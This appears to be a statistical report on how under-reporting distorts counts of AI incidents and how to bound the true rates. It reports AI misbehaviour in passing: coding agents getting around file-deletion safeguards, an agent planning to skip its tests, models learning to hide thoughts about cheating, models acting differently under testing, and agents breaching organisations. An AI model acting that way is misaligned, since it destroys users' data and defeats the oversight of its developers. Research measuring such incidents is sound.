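Investment scams that use deepfakes (fake video, images or voices made with AI) are harder to count. The FBI's complaint centre received about 73,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2025, of which about 4,400 mentioned AI. If only 4.8% of victims complain, those 4,400 represent about 92,000 victims. But victims often can't tell whether a scammer used AI. About 62,000 of the complaints concern a type of cryptocurrency fraud that the FBI associates with AI-generated media, and Mengesha and colleagues scale up that number to about 1.24 million victims. The two totals differ by a factor of 13, almost entirely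 because of the attribution stage (deciding which scams used AI).

The AI Incident Database has 21 matching entries for that year. One entry can cover many victims, so dividing 21 by either total would not give a meaningful reporting share. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the 21 entries cover between 23 and about 970,000 people harmed.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues searched posts on the social network X for AI incidents that databases miss. They looked for *scheming*, which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what developers or users want, and for related behaviour such as ignoring direct instructions. They kept only posts with a screenshot or a link to a conversation, scored the evidence on a nine-point scale, and merged posts about the same event. From 183,420 transcripts shared between October 2025 and March 2026, they identified 698 incidents. In some,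 coding agents got around safeguards against deleting files, and users lost important data.

The 698 incidents, from one website in six months, are nearly half as many as the AI Incident Database had collected on every subject in its history. The two counts use different definitions, and many of the 698 incidents did little harm. Still, the comparison suggests that news-based databases capture few failures of this kind.

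The search on X finds an incident only if a user notices the behaviour, takes a screenshot and posts it publicly in words that the search terms cover. X also attracts many people with a professional interest in AI, who may be more likely than other users to notice and post incidents. Actions that an agent hides successfully will never appear in the results. Without the monitoring data that developers hold, nobody can determine how many incidents go unreported, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues note that no organisation currently monitors scheming across all AI models.

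### Why companies hold back

Developers and the businesses that use their systems often know about incidents that the public doesn't. In their review of nine safety-critical industries, Wei and Heim identify one reason companies stay silent. Reporting systems can be used both to learn from failures and to hold companies responsible for them, but these purposes tend to conflict because a company has little reason to volunteer information to an agency that might fine it. Wei and Heim therefore suggest a separate system for each purpose. American aviation has at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of staff, in addition to its other channels.

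Companies may also see no financial reason to report. American law requires listed companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, but Allmendinger and colleagues found that this rarely leads them to report actual incidents. Of the 1,901 incidents they matched to filings, companies reported 33. A single failure may be too small to matter to a very large firm's investors. Companies do add general warnings, as when Meta added AI agents to its list of risks without saying that the risk had already materialised. The rule also doesn't cover most incidents, since 6,771 of the 9,001 concern no company registered with the US securities regulator. OpenAI, which isn't registered, is linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

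A useful report may also contain sensitive material. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) argues that investigators often need an agent's activity logs, browser history and chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. Public databases usually lack this information because they depend on voluntary reports. Without it, an editor may be unable to tell whether an agent deleted a folder because of a vague instruction, a software fault or a hidden command on a web page.

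Some firms deal with minor incidents themselves. Mengesha and colleagues found a sign of this in Verizon's data on cyberattacks against large financial companies, where between 87% and 96% of the recorded incidents involved a confirmed loss of data. Attackers are unlikely to succeed that often. More plausibly, large firms handle failed attacks internally and call in outside investigators, who supply much of Verizon's data, only when an attack succeeds.

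To change these incentives, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends mandatory disclosure of severe AI incidents and an anonymised voluntary database, modelled on NASA's aviation reporting system, at the US standards agency, NIST. It also urges insurers to pool their policyholders' incident data, which could include cases that never reach the press.

### How long disclosure takes

Some incidents do become public, but only months later. Three cases from 2026 illustrate the delay:

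- An OpenAI agent was active on an Australian Medicare portal in June, but the public didn't learn of it until September.
- Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, as the Anadolu Agency reported that month. The breaches dated back to April.
- Google confirmed in September that a breach had occurred during its own testing in May.

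Each incident took three months or more to become public. These cases are too few and too unusual to give an average delay. They are also biased towards short delays, because an incident from May that a company will disclose next year isn't yet on any list.

A reporting delay lowers r for the most recent part of a record. Suppose a database contains no file deletions for the past year, half of all deletions are eventually reported, and reports take three months to arrive, so the empty record covers only nine months. With the gamma prior used earlier (mean 4), the estimate is 2.3 deletions a year, compared with 2.0 if reports arrived immediately. Mengesha and colleagues allow for this by ignoring the latest three months when their software compares two periods, but three months would have been too short for the Google case.

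The databases are a poor source for measuring delays. Allmendinger and colleagues found when the harm began for only 1,036 of their 1,901 matched incidents, and had to use the date listed in the database for the other 865. The European Commission's draft template for incident reports asks for the start date, the end date and the date of detection. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the template doesn't formally define these terms, so "end date" could mean the day the company fixed the system or the day the harm stopped.

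### Who has to report

The European Union's AI Act requires reports of *serious incidents*, such as a death, serious damage to health or property, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights. Reports on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in safety-critical settings, must reach national authorities within two days for disrupted infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other cases. According to the National Law Review, an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, and the delay appears to cover their incident reports. The reporting duty already applies to providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classes as posing *systemic risk*. They report to the EU's AI Office.

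In California, a law known as SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems. They must report a *critical safety incident* to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition covers four kinds of event:

- theft of, tampering with or other unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury
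- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour

New York's RAISE Act will apply from January 2027 and adopts California's definition. An earlier version covered only events that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused a billion dollars in damage.

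Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction with mandatory reporting specific to AI incidents as of May 2026. Wei and Heim also count China, where 2023 rules require generative AI providers to report illegal content to the government.

These laws may not help outside analysts much, because the European and American rules don't require authorities to publish the reports. The reporting rate r could be close to 1 for a regulator's files but close to 0 for the public record. The laws' definitions would also rarely cover an agent deleting a user's files.

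A broader reporting duty can reveal much more, as it does for self-driving cars. Since 2021, the US road safety regulator has required certain companies to report crashes that caused specified damage or injuries if an automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. Mengesha and colleagues found 1,021 such reports for 2025 in the regulator's data. They classify this count as direct measurement, although several companies may report the same crash. For these crashes, r is probably high, so an analyst can estimate the rate per mile without guessing how many went unreported.

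### What test results say about detection rates

Published results rarely include the repeated trials on models of confirmed capability needed to measure d directly. They do show that a test's outcome depends on how evaluators draw out a capability and how they score it.

A clear recent example is ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzle environments that people can solve completely. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard *harness* (the software that connects a model to the test and manages what it sees and remembers) and 99.9% with one that uses memory-management features designed by OpenAI.

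If evaluators had decided beforehand that a score above 90% would count as having the capability, they would have reported a negative result with the first harness and a positive one with the second. If the second result reflects what the model can do, the first was a false negative. The foundation uses the standard harness to compare different companies' models fairly, and it works well for that. The higher score is more relevant to what a determined user could get the model to do.

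One miss isn't enough to estimate a detection rate, but it supports the earlier warning about shared causes of failure. If a harness gives a model a poor memory, ten runs with it would all have the same weakness.

The scoring method also affects the result of an evaluation. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures *time horizons*, the length of task (in a skilled person's working time) that a model completes half the time. In June 2026 it published three different horizons for the same model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and said that its figures were not robust. The differences reflect the method of measurement, so an evaluator whose threshold lay between the lowest and highest figures could report the model as above or below it.

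Ezell and colleagues cite research in which agents performed better with more computing power during the test, because they could try a task repeatedly, search more systematically or reason for longer. A test that allows little computing power therefore has a lower d for capabilities that take many attempts. Faults in the surrounding software can also hide an ability. In one example from Ezell and colleagues, a programming agent fails to fix a bug because the software doesn't show it all the error messages.

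Wrongly crediting a model with a skill raises the false-alarm rate f. Ezell and colleagues describe an evaluation in which an OpenAI agent's chain of thought showed a plan to cheat by skipping the tests meant to check its code. A scorer who looked only at the final result could have credited the agent with a skill it hadn't shown. Reading the reasoning helps catch such cases, but the same research found that penalising a model for thinking about cheating can teach it to hide those thoughts. Models may also behave differently when they recognise they are being tested.

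This evidence doesn't give a numerical range for d or f. The range of 0.3 to 0.9 for the network test is still a guess, and the ARC result is a reason to take the low end seriously when evaluators have tried only one harness. If the true minimum were nearer 0.1, a failed network test would offer almost no reassurance, as the earlier calculations showed.

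## Data and assumptions that narrow the reporting range

Three reported file deletions a year could mean 6 incidents if 50% are reported, or 60 if 5% are, because the count alone can't separate the incident rate λ from the reporting share r. Other evidence can help separate them, but most kinds limit only one end of the range for r. Ruling out a high incident rate requires a minimum for r, which is harder to establish than a maximum.

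### Overlap between databases

Suppose database A holds 40 incidents in which an AI agent deleted data, database B holds 30, and 12 appear in both. If an incident's chance of entering B doesn't depend on whether it is in A, then A should hold about the same share of B's incidents as of all incidents. It holds 12 of B's 30, or 40%, so its own 40 incidents are about 40% of the total, which is therefore about 100. In general,

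total ≈ (number in A × number in B) / (number in both)

This is the *Lincoln–Petersen estimate*, which biologists use to count animals by tagging one sample and checking how many tags turn up in the next (*capture–recapture*). Berenberg and Bagrow (2018), in *Inferring the size of the causal universe*, applied it to three collections of short statements about causes and effects. Because the same cause or effect often appears in different words, they treated two descriptions as the same if their similarity in meaning scored above 0.95. They estimated that the collections covered about 6% of some 293,000 causes and effects. The simple formula is biased in small samples, so they used a refined version, which gives a total of 104 in the deletion example, with a standard deviation of 21.

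The sampling error is the smaller problem. If both databases draw on the same news stories, an incident in A is much more likely to be in B than an incident that A missed. Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues (2020), in *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys*, measure this with an *odds ratio*: the odds that an incident in A is also in B, divided by the odds that an incident outside A is in B. An odds ratio of 1 means that the databases are independent. For two databases, the definition rearranges to

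unseen incidents = odds ratio × (number only in A × number only in B) / (number in both)

In the example, 28 incidents are only in A and 18 are only in B, so the number missing from both databases is 42 times the odds ratio.

| Odds ratio | Unseen incidents | Total | Share that A holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 100 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 126 | 184 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 420 | 478 | 0.08 |

As the odds ratio ranges from 1 to 10, the number of unseen incidents varies tenfold and A's share varies by a factor of 4.8. An odds ratio of 10 is plausible, because it would arise if only about 100 of the 478 deletions ever made the news and the databases picked from those 100 independently.

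Epidemiologists have the same problem. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* points out that the hospital doctors who code a diagnosis often also notify the other registers. This inflates the overlap between registers and makes the estimated number of cases too low. Similarly, one article about an AI incident can prompt a volunteer to submit it to one database and lead another database's software to pick it up. The simple estimate is therefore best treated as a minimum for the total and a maximum for r.

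Analysts can still test how much dependence between lists affects an estimate. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) varied the odds ratio between two lists from human rights work and found that, even under stronger positive dependence, the estimates stayed within a factor of ten of the one that assumed independence. That range is too wide for setting an insurance premium, but it still excludes many possible values.

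A third database lets analysts estimate how strongly each pair of databases is related. In *Improving estimates of pertussis burden in Ontario, Canada 2010–2017*, a study of whooping cough, all the sources depended on one another, and the model allowed for dependence between each pair. But analysts must then assume that the link between A and B is equally strong whether or not an incident is in C, and they can't test this with the data. The estimate is also sensitive to small changes in the counts. In an illustration by Sun and colleagues, three samples from a population of 100 people miss 49 of them. The three-sample formula gives an estimate of 74 people missed, which would rise to 148 if two people, rather than one, had appeared in all three samples.

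No one appears to have published a capture–recapture estimate for AI incidents, although the data needed for one exist. Allmendinger and colleagues had to find the duplicates among the three main databases to merge them. Their published counts don't show the overlap, because the team credited each duplicate to the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC.

Matching errors also distort the estimate. If the analyst in the example overlooked three of the 12 shared incidents, the estimated total would rise from 100 to 133. Such mistakes are likely with AI databases, where Mengesha and colleagues found that some entries describe a cluster of related events or a general pattern instead of a single incident.

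A list compiled from sources other than the news would be more useful than another news-based list. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) collects public disclosures of AI agent failures, and its largest block of records comes from one independent research site. Vendors with mature disclosure programmes are more visible in it, but this bias differs from that of journalists.

### Repeat reports of one incident

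Reports of fallen trees and potholes are ambiguous in the same way. A neighbourhood with few reports may have few problems or residents who don't report them. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) uses duplicate reports to separate the two explanations. The first report establishes that a problem exists, and the reports that follow, before the city deals with it, show how quickly residents report it.

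One method for estimating the reporting rate assumes that reports about an open problem arrive at random at a steady rate. It divides the total number of reports after the first by the total time spent waiting for them, across all problems. The estimate provably still works if the waiting time ends at a moment that depends on the reports so far, such as an inspection that several calls prompted. But some stopping rules break the method. For example, if counting always stopped just before the second report, the estimated rate would always be zero.

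Suppose a developer knows of 50 software faults, each affecting many users, and receives 100 further reports of them over a combined 400 weeks between first report and repair. Reports arrive at 0.25 a week per fault, so the first one takes four weeks on average. A fault that lasts eight weeks has an 86% chance of being reported at least once, and one that lasts a week has a 22% chance. The developer can therefore estimate the share of faults reported at each duration without knowing how many went unreported.

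Liu and colleagues analysed over 100,000 reports to New York's parks department and over 900,000 to two Chicago departments. They removed repeat calls by the same person from the New York data and checked their method against storm damage, whose timing is roughly known. Residents reported a problem faster if it was more hazardous. Adjusted for the type of problem, the reporting rate in downtown Manhattan was three times that in Queens. In New York, reporting was faster in neighbourhoods with higher incomes, more graduates, a denser population and a larger share of white residents.

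The AI Incident Database has more than four reports per incident, but they are poorly suited to this method because most are news articles, and the second article is often written because of the first. Posts on X have a similar flaw. Shaffer Shane and colleagues merged 895 of them into 698 incidents, an average of 1.28 posts each. If posts about an incident were independent and equally likely for every incident, that average would imply that about 40% of incidents got a post. This figure is almost certainly too high, because fourteen of the incidents went viral and attracted several posts each, and users who pass on a story add duplicates without reducing the number of unseen incidents.

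A file deletion usually affects one user, who either reports it or doesn't, so the method is better suited to faults that many users run into separately, such as an update that makes an agent misread a common command. A developer's own support tickets are the best data for it.

### Audits and planted cases

The most direct way to estimate r is to take incidents known to have happened and count how many were recorded. If 10 of 50 were, the estimate is 0.20, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.10 to 0.34. Three reports a year would then imply a long-run average of about 9 to 30 deletions a year, instead of 6 to 60. With 40 of 200, the interval narrows to about 0.15 to 0.26.

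An audit's precision depends mainly on the number of cases that reach the record, so it is lowest when reporting is worst. If 2 of 50 cases reach the record, the interval runs from 0.005 to 0.14, a 28-fold range. If none do, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.06, and the lower limit is zero.

The 50 cases can be planted or real. Planting them is easy at the last stages of reporting. With the editors' consent, a tester could submit 50 realistic reports to a database and count how many the staff accept and classify correctly. But this measures only the last stages, so the result is a maximum for r. Editors who expect planted reports may also read more carefully than usual.

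To cover the early stages, a tester would have to delete the files of people who don't know about the test, which is hard to justify unless the files are copies. Volunteers who know they are in a study watch their folders more closely. Planted deletions may also differ from real ones, which perhaps happen more often in long, messy sessions where it is difficult to tell what the agent did.

Real cases avoid these problems if they come from a source independent of the public record. A developer could draw 50 deletions at random from its activity logs and search the databases for each one. Customer complaints would be a worse source, because people who complain to the company are probably also more likely to complain in public, which would make r look too high. No published audit of this kind appears to exist for AI incidents.

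### Corrections for delay and attention

Abraham and colleagues built their public-health model of AI incidents to correct for late reports, growing use and media attention. For late reports, they fit a curve to the number of days between each incident and its report. For self-driving vehicles, the curve has a median of about 17 days, but the average delay in the data is 170 days because a few reports arrive very late.

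The correction divides a recent count by the share of reports that should have arrived already. On the fitted curve, an incident from 30 days ago has about a 59% chance of being on record, so three recorded incidents of that age would become about five. The correction accounts only for reports that have yet to arrive, not for incidents that are never reported.

To study the effect of attention, they use deepfakes as a case and measure public interest by Google's index of searches for the word. A regression separates the part of the monthly incident count that varies with searches from the rest. It also adjusts for the spread of the tools, which they approximate by the popularity of eight deepfake programs on the code-sharing site GitHub. Raw counts surged in 2023, but the adjusted series shifted upwards earlier, in March 2022. The estimated effect of attention was large, with a rate ratio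 of 1.88, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

Correcting for search interest could remove part of a real increase in deepfake fraud, because a wave of fraud would also make people search for the word "deepfake". Even a perfect correction would show only how r changes over time, not how high it is.

### Limits on who gets checked

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, health authorities knew how many people they had tested and how many tests were positive, but not how many untested people were infected. The economists Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari derived limits on the share of people infected from the weak assumptions that between 60% and 90% of negative results were correct and that infection was at least as common among the tested as among the untested.

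Stoye (2021), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, kept the second assumption, which is hard to dispute when most people tested have symptoms, and replaced the first with the assumption that the test detects between 70% and 95% of infections. For the first day of data from Illinois, in March 2020, this lowers the maximum infected share from 46% to 13%.

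The difference arises because the first assumption, that up to 40% of negative results may be wrong, keeps the maximum from ever falling below 40%, even if every test is negative. In the Illinois data, it also implies that the test detects only 20% to 50% of infections, which conflicted with medical opinion. Stoye concedes that Manski and Molinari might not have chosen the same figures for other places. But his assumption is the better starting point, because researchers can study a test's detection rate without knowing how common the disease is.

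The narrower limits mattered because people were then disputing how deadly COVID-19 was. By late April, the limits implied that it killed at least 0.26% of infected people in Italy. Manski and Molinari's assumptions gave a minimum of 0.10%, which is close to figures for influenza.

Stoye also allows assumptions about how strongly testing targeted the infected. He measures this with κ, the odds that an infected person is tested divided by the odds that an uninfected person is. The weak assumption is that κ is at least 1. Assuming κ is at least 2 lowers the maximum for Illinois on that first day to 7%, and assuming it is at least 5 lowers it to under 4%.

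A developer that reviews some of its agent's sessions is in much the same position. Suppose staff review 2% of sessions, choosing the suspicious ones first, and find a wrongful deletion in 1% of those. Suppose also that they catch between 70% and 95% of the deletions in the sessions they review and never raise a false alarm. Stoye's formulas then give these limits for all sessions:

| Assumption about which sessions staff review | Sessions with a deletion |
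|---|---|
| Those with a deletion are at least as likely to get a review (κ ≥ 1) | 0.02% to 1.4% |
| Their odds of a review are at least five times as high (κ ≥ 5) | 0.02% to 0.31% |
| Their odds are five to ten times as high (5 ≤ κ ≤ 10) | 0.13% to 0.31% |

The first row requires almost no knowledge but gives the maximum that someone looking for reassurance wants. The last row is only as reliable as the evidence that κ is between 5 and 10. A developer could get that evidence by also reviewing a small random sample of sessions, although a large enough random sample would make the other assumptions unnecessary.

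### When the reference is imperfect too

Trials of tests and audits both compare results with a reference that is assumed to be correct. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (Obradović, 2023) shows how to calculate the range of possible error rates when the reference makes mistakes. The final study of BinaxNOW, a rapid COVID-19 test, found that it missed 15.4% of the infections that laboratory PCR tests detected. If PCR detects 90% of infections and never gives a false positive, the rapid test's true miss rate was between 20% and 23.9%.

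Of 100 infected people, PCR finds 90, and the rapid test finds 84.6% of those, or about 76. The rapid test may also detect some of the ten that PCR missed, but at most about four, because few people with a negative PCR result had a positive rapid test. Its true miss rate is therefore at least 20%.

The same arithmetic applies to the detection rate d of a capability test. Suppose evaluators measured d = 0.8 for the network test on models that a more thorough test had flagged as capable. If the thorough test misses 10% of capable models and never flags an incapable one, the network test detects 72 of every 100 capable models, plus anywhere from none to all of the ten that the thorough test misses, so d is between 0.72 and 0.82. With the false-alarm rate of 0.05, a prior of 20% would fall to between 4.5% and 6.9% if a model failed the network test, instead of to the 5% that d = 0.8 gives.

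Obradović narrows such ranges further by assuming that when the reference makes an error, the other test is more likely than not to make the same one. The assumption is plausible if both capability tests use the same harness, and it would cut the maximum for d to 0.77. Similarly, if the developer's logs miss the same subtle deletions that users miss, an audit that checks an incident database against those logs will overestimate r.

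### Outside totals

Another approach is to get the total number of incidents from another source. Brennan and colleagues tested how well statistical models estimate the total without such a source, using medical data with a known total. They treated hospital admissions as the "reported" cases and withheld the outpatient visits.

For injuries from violence, the model used two assumptions, that men are more likely than women to be admitted and that the share admitted is probably near one half. It overestimated the share for both sexes, and its confidence intervals for the share covered almost the whole range from 0 to 1. Its estimate of the total was still reasonable, and better than one that ignored the missing cases. For diabetes, the model used much stronger information, the true average share of about 1%. Its misfit score (lower is better) was 749, compared with 450 for a model fitted to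 the complete data and 37,400 for one that ignored the missing cases.

So one good figure for the average share is very useful, and the model's structure contributes less than it seems to. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that they chose that structure after looking at the complete data, which an analyst of AI incidents couldn't do.

Self-driving cars come closest to having an independent count of incidents. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The database recorded zero to four incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The two monthly series had a correlation of only 0.12, and shifting one by up to six months in either direction didn't make the correlation significant.

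The database's low counts would weaken the correlation even if r were constant, but the events of October 2023 suggest that r does change. When Cruise suspended its driverless cars, its collisions fell to nearly zero, while incidents in the database rose because of the news coverage. An analyst who calculated r from one year's state reports and applied it to the next month's news would therefore get a poor estimate.

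For common harms without mandatory reports, a survey can estimate the total number of cases. If 5,000 randomly chosen users of AI agents answered and ten said an agent had lost their files in the past year, the upper end of the 95% interval for the true rate would be about 3.8 times the lower end. The estimate also depends on accurate answers. If one unaffected user in a thousand wrongly blamed an agent, about five of the ten cases would be false.

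### Which evidence is worth collecting first

The table ranks the methods by how much they narrow the range for a harm like file deletion, and lists what each would require. The widths come from the examples above, so they depend on the figures chosen there.

| Evidence | What it limits | Width of the range | Feasibility for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of 50 known incidents | Both ends of r | 3.4-fold if 10 reach the record | Needs a developer's logs |
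| User survey | Both ends of λ | 3.8-fold with ten cases | Possible now for common harms |
| Reviewed sessions | Both ends of λ | 68-fold, or 2.4-fold if κ is 5 to 10 | Needs a developer's review figures |
| Overlap between databases | Maximum for r, unless the odds ratio has a limit | 4.8-fold for odds ratios of 1 to 10 | Possible now with public data |
| Repeat reports | r for faults that last | Depends on the number of repeats | Needs support tickets |
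| Delay and attention | Changes in r only | Does not narrow the level | Already in use |

An audit gives the narrowest range that doesn't depend on a guess about κ, but only a developer can provide a good sample. Anyone can run a survey without permission, and the result is almost as precise, so a survey is probably the best first step for file deletions. Reviewed sessions are more useful than their 68-fold range suggests for deciding whether a risk is small enough to accept, because the upper limit follows from an assumption that few people would dispute.

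Surveys and developers' logs are less useful for rare harms. If one user in a million suffers a harm each year, a survey of 5,000 users would almost certainly find no cases, and even a developer's logs might contain only a handful. The overlap between databases may then be the only evidence available. It can show that incidents are missing from the record, but it can't rule out that many are missing.

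## How far an AI incident record narrows a risk estimate

The file-deletion estimates so far started from a gamma prior with a mean of 4 incidents a year, which was a convenient choice. People who build risk models for AI usually start from expert judgement, and their ranges are often much wider. Whether incident reports narrow such a range depends on how wide it was, how many reports came in and how well the analyst knows the reporting share r.

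### How current risk models get their numbers

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has published some of the most detailed attempts to model AI risk quantitatively. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the general method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. The team first estimates these factors for a world without useful AI. Experts then judge how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty, and a simulation combines their answers into a distribution of yearly damage.

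One of the nine models covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms by criminal groups of about ten people. The team started from roughly 700 groups that use rented ransomware and multiplied by rough estimates of the shares with the right size, targets and methods. This left about ten groups, with a 90% range of 1 to 40. The 90% range for attempts per group is 75 to 500 a year. If the two ranges are independent and roughly lognormal (explained below), the total is between about 150 and 9,700 attempts a year, a 63-fold range, before the model accounts for AI.

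Nine cybersecurity experts then estimated the effect of AI on this scenario. Each gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range, then revised these answers after a group discussion. For the other eight scenarios, language models gave the estimates instead of experts. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities of success, so incident data could be particularly useful for estimating how often attacks occur. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

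Records of past attacks inform the estimates for a world without AI, but the risk models don't update on reports of AI incidents. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues consider such reports too scarce for robust quantitative analysis and not necessarily informative about new AI models, although they want to include them as more data arrive. None of the four factors is the share of attacks that get reported. The cyber paper acknowledges that victims may keep attacks quiet and can report only those they detect. It handles this with a review by an outside expert and with confidence intervals that combine uncertainty about reporting with all other uncertainty.

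Murray and colleagues also considered the approach that this reference describes. Citing Walley, they say that sets of probabilities represent interval-valued beliefs cleanly but can be demanding to calculate with. They chose Bayesian networks, which link the factors in a diagram and give each a single probability distribution. They also expect that if a model explicitly included the chance that evaluators had failed to draw out an AI system's full abilities, this factor, which corresponds to the detection rate d here, would dominate all the others.

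Another SaferAI paper, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), calls for risk models that developers keep updating with evaluations, incidents and the results of deliberate attempts to provoke harmful behaviour. Work from 2026 does part of this. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* sets out a Bayesian framework and recommends bounds that allow for unreported incidents when analysts compare groups. Abraham and colleagues correct incident counts for delay, use and attention, but conclude that nobody can determine exact likelihoods from current reporting. No published model appears to combine an expert range, a count of AI incidents and a range for r in one update.

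### One update in full

Suppose the experts' 90% range for file deletions is 1 to 100 a year, five reports arrive in a year, all genuine, and r is between 0.05 and 0.5.

The calculation is easiest with a *lognormal distribution*, in which the logarithm of the incident rate λ follows a bell curve. It suits this range because errors of ten times too high and ten times too low count as equally large. In natural logarithms, the experts' range runs from 0 to 4.61, with its centre at 2.30, or 10 incidents a year. A 90% range is 3.29 standard deviations wide, so the standard deviation σ is 4.61/3.29 = 1.40.

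If r has a known value, the rate that best explains the record is k/r. The chance variation in a count of k gives the logarithm of this rate a standard deviation of about 1/√k, or 0.45 for five reports. Bayes' theorem then averages the two centres, weighting each by one over its squared standard deviation:

centre = [ln(10)/σ² + k · ln(k/r)] / (1/σ² + k)

standard deviation = 1/√(1/σ² + k)

The experts' weight is 1/1.40² = 0.51 and the record's weight is 5, so the record has 91% of the weight in the average. The new standard deviation is 1/√5.51 = 0.43, and the 90% range runs from about half the central estimate to about twice it.

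| Reporting share | Rate that best explains the record | Centre after the update | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.5 | 10 | 10 | 5 to 20 |
| r = 0.05 | 100 | 81 | 40 to 163 |

For either value of r, the record narrows the range from 100-fold to about 4-fold. But the analyst doesn't know r, and the generalized Bayes rule uses the lowest and highest figures across both values, which gives 5 to 163 incidents a year, or about 33-fold. The exact Poisson likelihood gives 4.3 to 151, or 35-fold, so the approximation is good enough here.

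The upper end rose from 100 to 163, so a year with only five reports did not rule out the worst estimates. The range narrowed only because the lower end rose fivefold.

More reports would narrow the range, but not below 10-fold, which was also the limit with the gamma prior. If reports continued at five a year, the range would be about 8 to 123, or 16-fold, after ten years and still nearly 12-fold after a century.

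### When a record narrows the experts' range

If the experts had been more confident and given a 20-fold range of 2.2 to 45 deletions a year, updating on the same five reports would give a range of 5.2 to 124. That range is 24-fold, wider than the one the experts started with.

A general rule follows from the formulas. Write E for the ratio between the ends of the experts' range and R for the ratio between the ends of the range for r. Under the lognormal approximation, the record narrows the range only if

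E > R^(1 + 1/√(1 + kσ²))

An incident record narrows a risk estimate only if the experts' initial uncertainty is greater than the combined uncertainty from reporting and chance variation. With unlimited reports, the exponent is 1, so the experts' range has to be wider than the range for r. With few reports, chance variation raises the exponent. If the range for r is tenfold, the experts' range must be at least 26-fold with five reports and 15-fold with fifty.

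The rule concerns only the width of the range, and a record can be informative without narrowing it. The experts with the 20-fold range learned that both ends of their range were too low. This isn't dilation, because the new range doesn't contain the old one. Someone who has to decide whether an agent deletes files more than five times a year has a much clearer answer than before, even though the range is wider.

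The rule also assumes that the experts' range is accurate. To check whether the nine experts knew how uncertain they were, Murray and colleagues compared the width of each expert's ranges with the distance between that expert's best guesses and the group's average. An expert whose guesses are far from the average should usually give wider ranges. The correlation ran from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with an average of 0.38, so some of them probably gave ranges that were too narrow or too wide. If experts give a 20-fold range when a 100-fold range would be accurate, a record that seems to add uncertainty is correcting a range that was too narrow.

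### Comparisons over time and between systems

An analyst may care more about whether λ is rising than about its level. If r is constant, it cancels when two years are compared, leaving chance variation as the only source of uncertainty. Suppose reports rise from 5 one year to 15 the next. The logarithm of the ratio has a standard deviation of about √(1/5 + 1/15) = 0.52, so the true ratio is probably between 1.3 and 7, and incidents have very likely become more common.

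If r can take any value from 0.05 to 0.5 in each year, the range for the ratio widens tenfold in each direction, to between 0.13 and 70. A rise in reports then shows a rise in incidents only if reports grew more than tenfold, the ratio of the highest reporting share to the lowest, with some margin for chance. If the earlier year had five reports, the later year would need about 107. If the analyst can argue that r has at most doubled, 23 would be enough. Reading a trend therefore depends mostly on limiting how much r could have changed, which is often easier than estimating r itself. A database with the same editors, sources and definitions in both years gives some grounds for a limit.

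The same problem affects a test that SaferAI proposes for its own models. If a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and yearly estimates made with consistent methods show no increase, Murray and colleagues would count that as significant evidence against the model. That is reasonable if reporting is stable, but if the reporting share could have fallen tenfold over the same period, a flat count would be compatible with the prediction. They also note that AI capabilities and attack statistics are both changing quickly, which makes it hard to attribute a change in one to the other.

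The yearly totals of the AI Incident Database are probably the most familiar trend in the field. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) charts them from 2012 to 2024, with the caveat that they rely on public media reports and probably understate the real number. According to Abraham and colleagues, the database held 1,200 incidents on 13 October 2025. It held 1,460 by mid-2026, so its editors were adding roughly 30 a month. The first 1,200 average about seven a month when counted from the start of 2012.

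A fourfold increase in the pace of new entries is far too large to be chance. But r's range spans a factor of ten, so if r may have moved anywhere within it, incidents may not have become more common. If r has at most doubled, incidents have at least doubled. The whole database held only 1,200 entries, so a tenfold rise on the chart could only have started from a year with fewer than 110 entries, and two recent, busy years can't differ by that much.

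Our World in Data also notes that the database's editors add incidents to past years as they find them. The latest year on any copy of the chart is therefore likely to be less complete than the years before it. A fall in the latest year could be an effect of this delay, and a rise could be larger than it looks.

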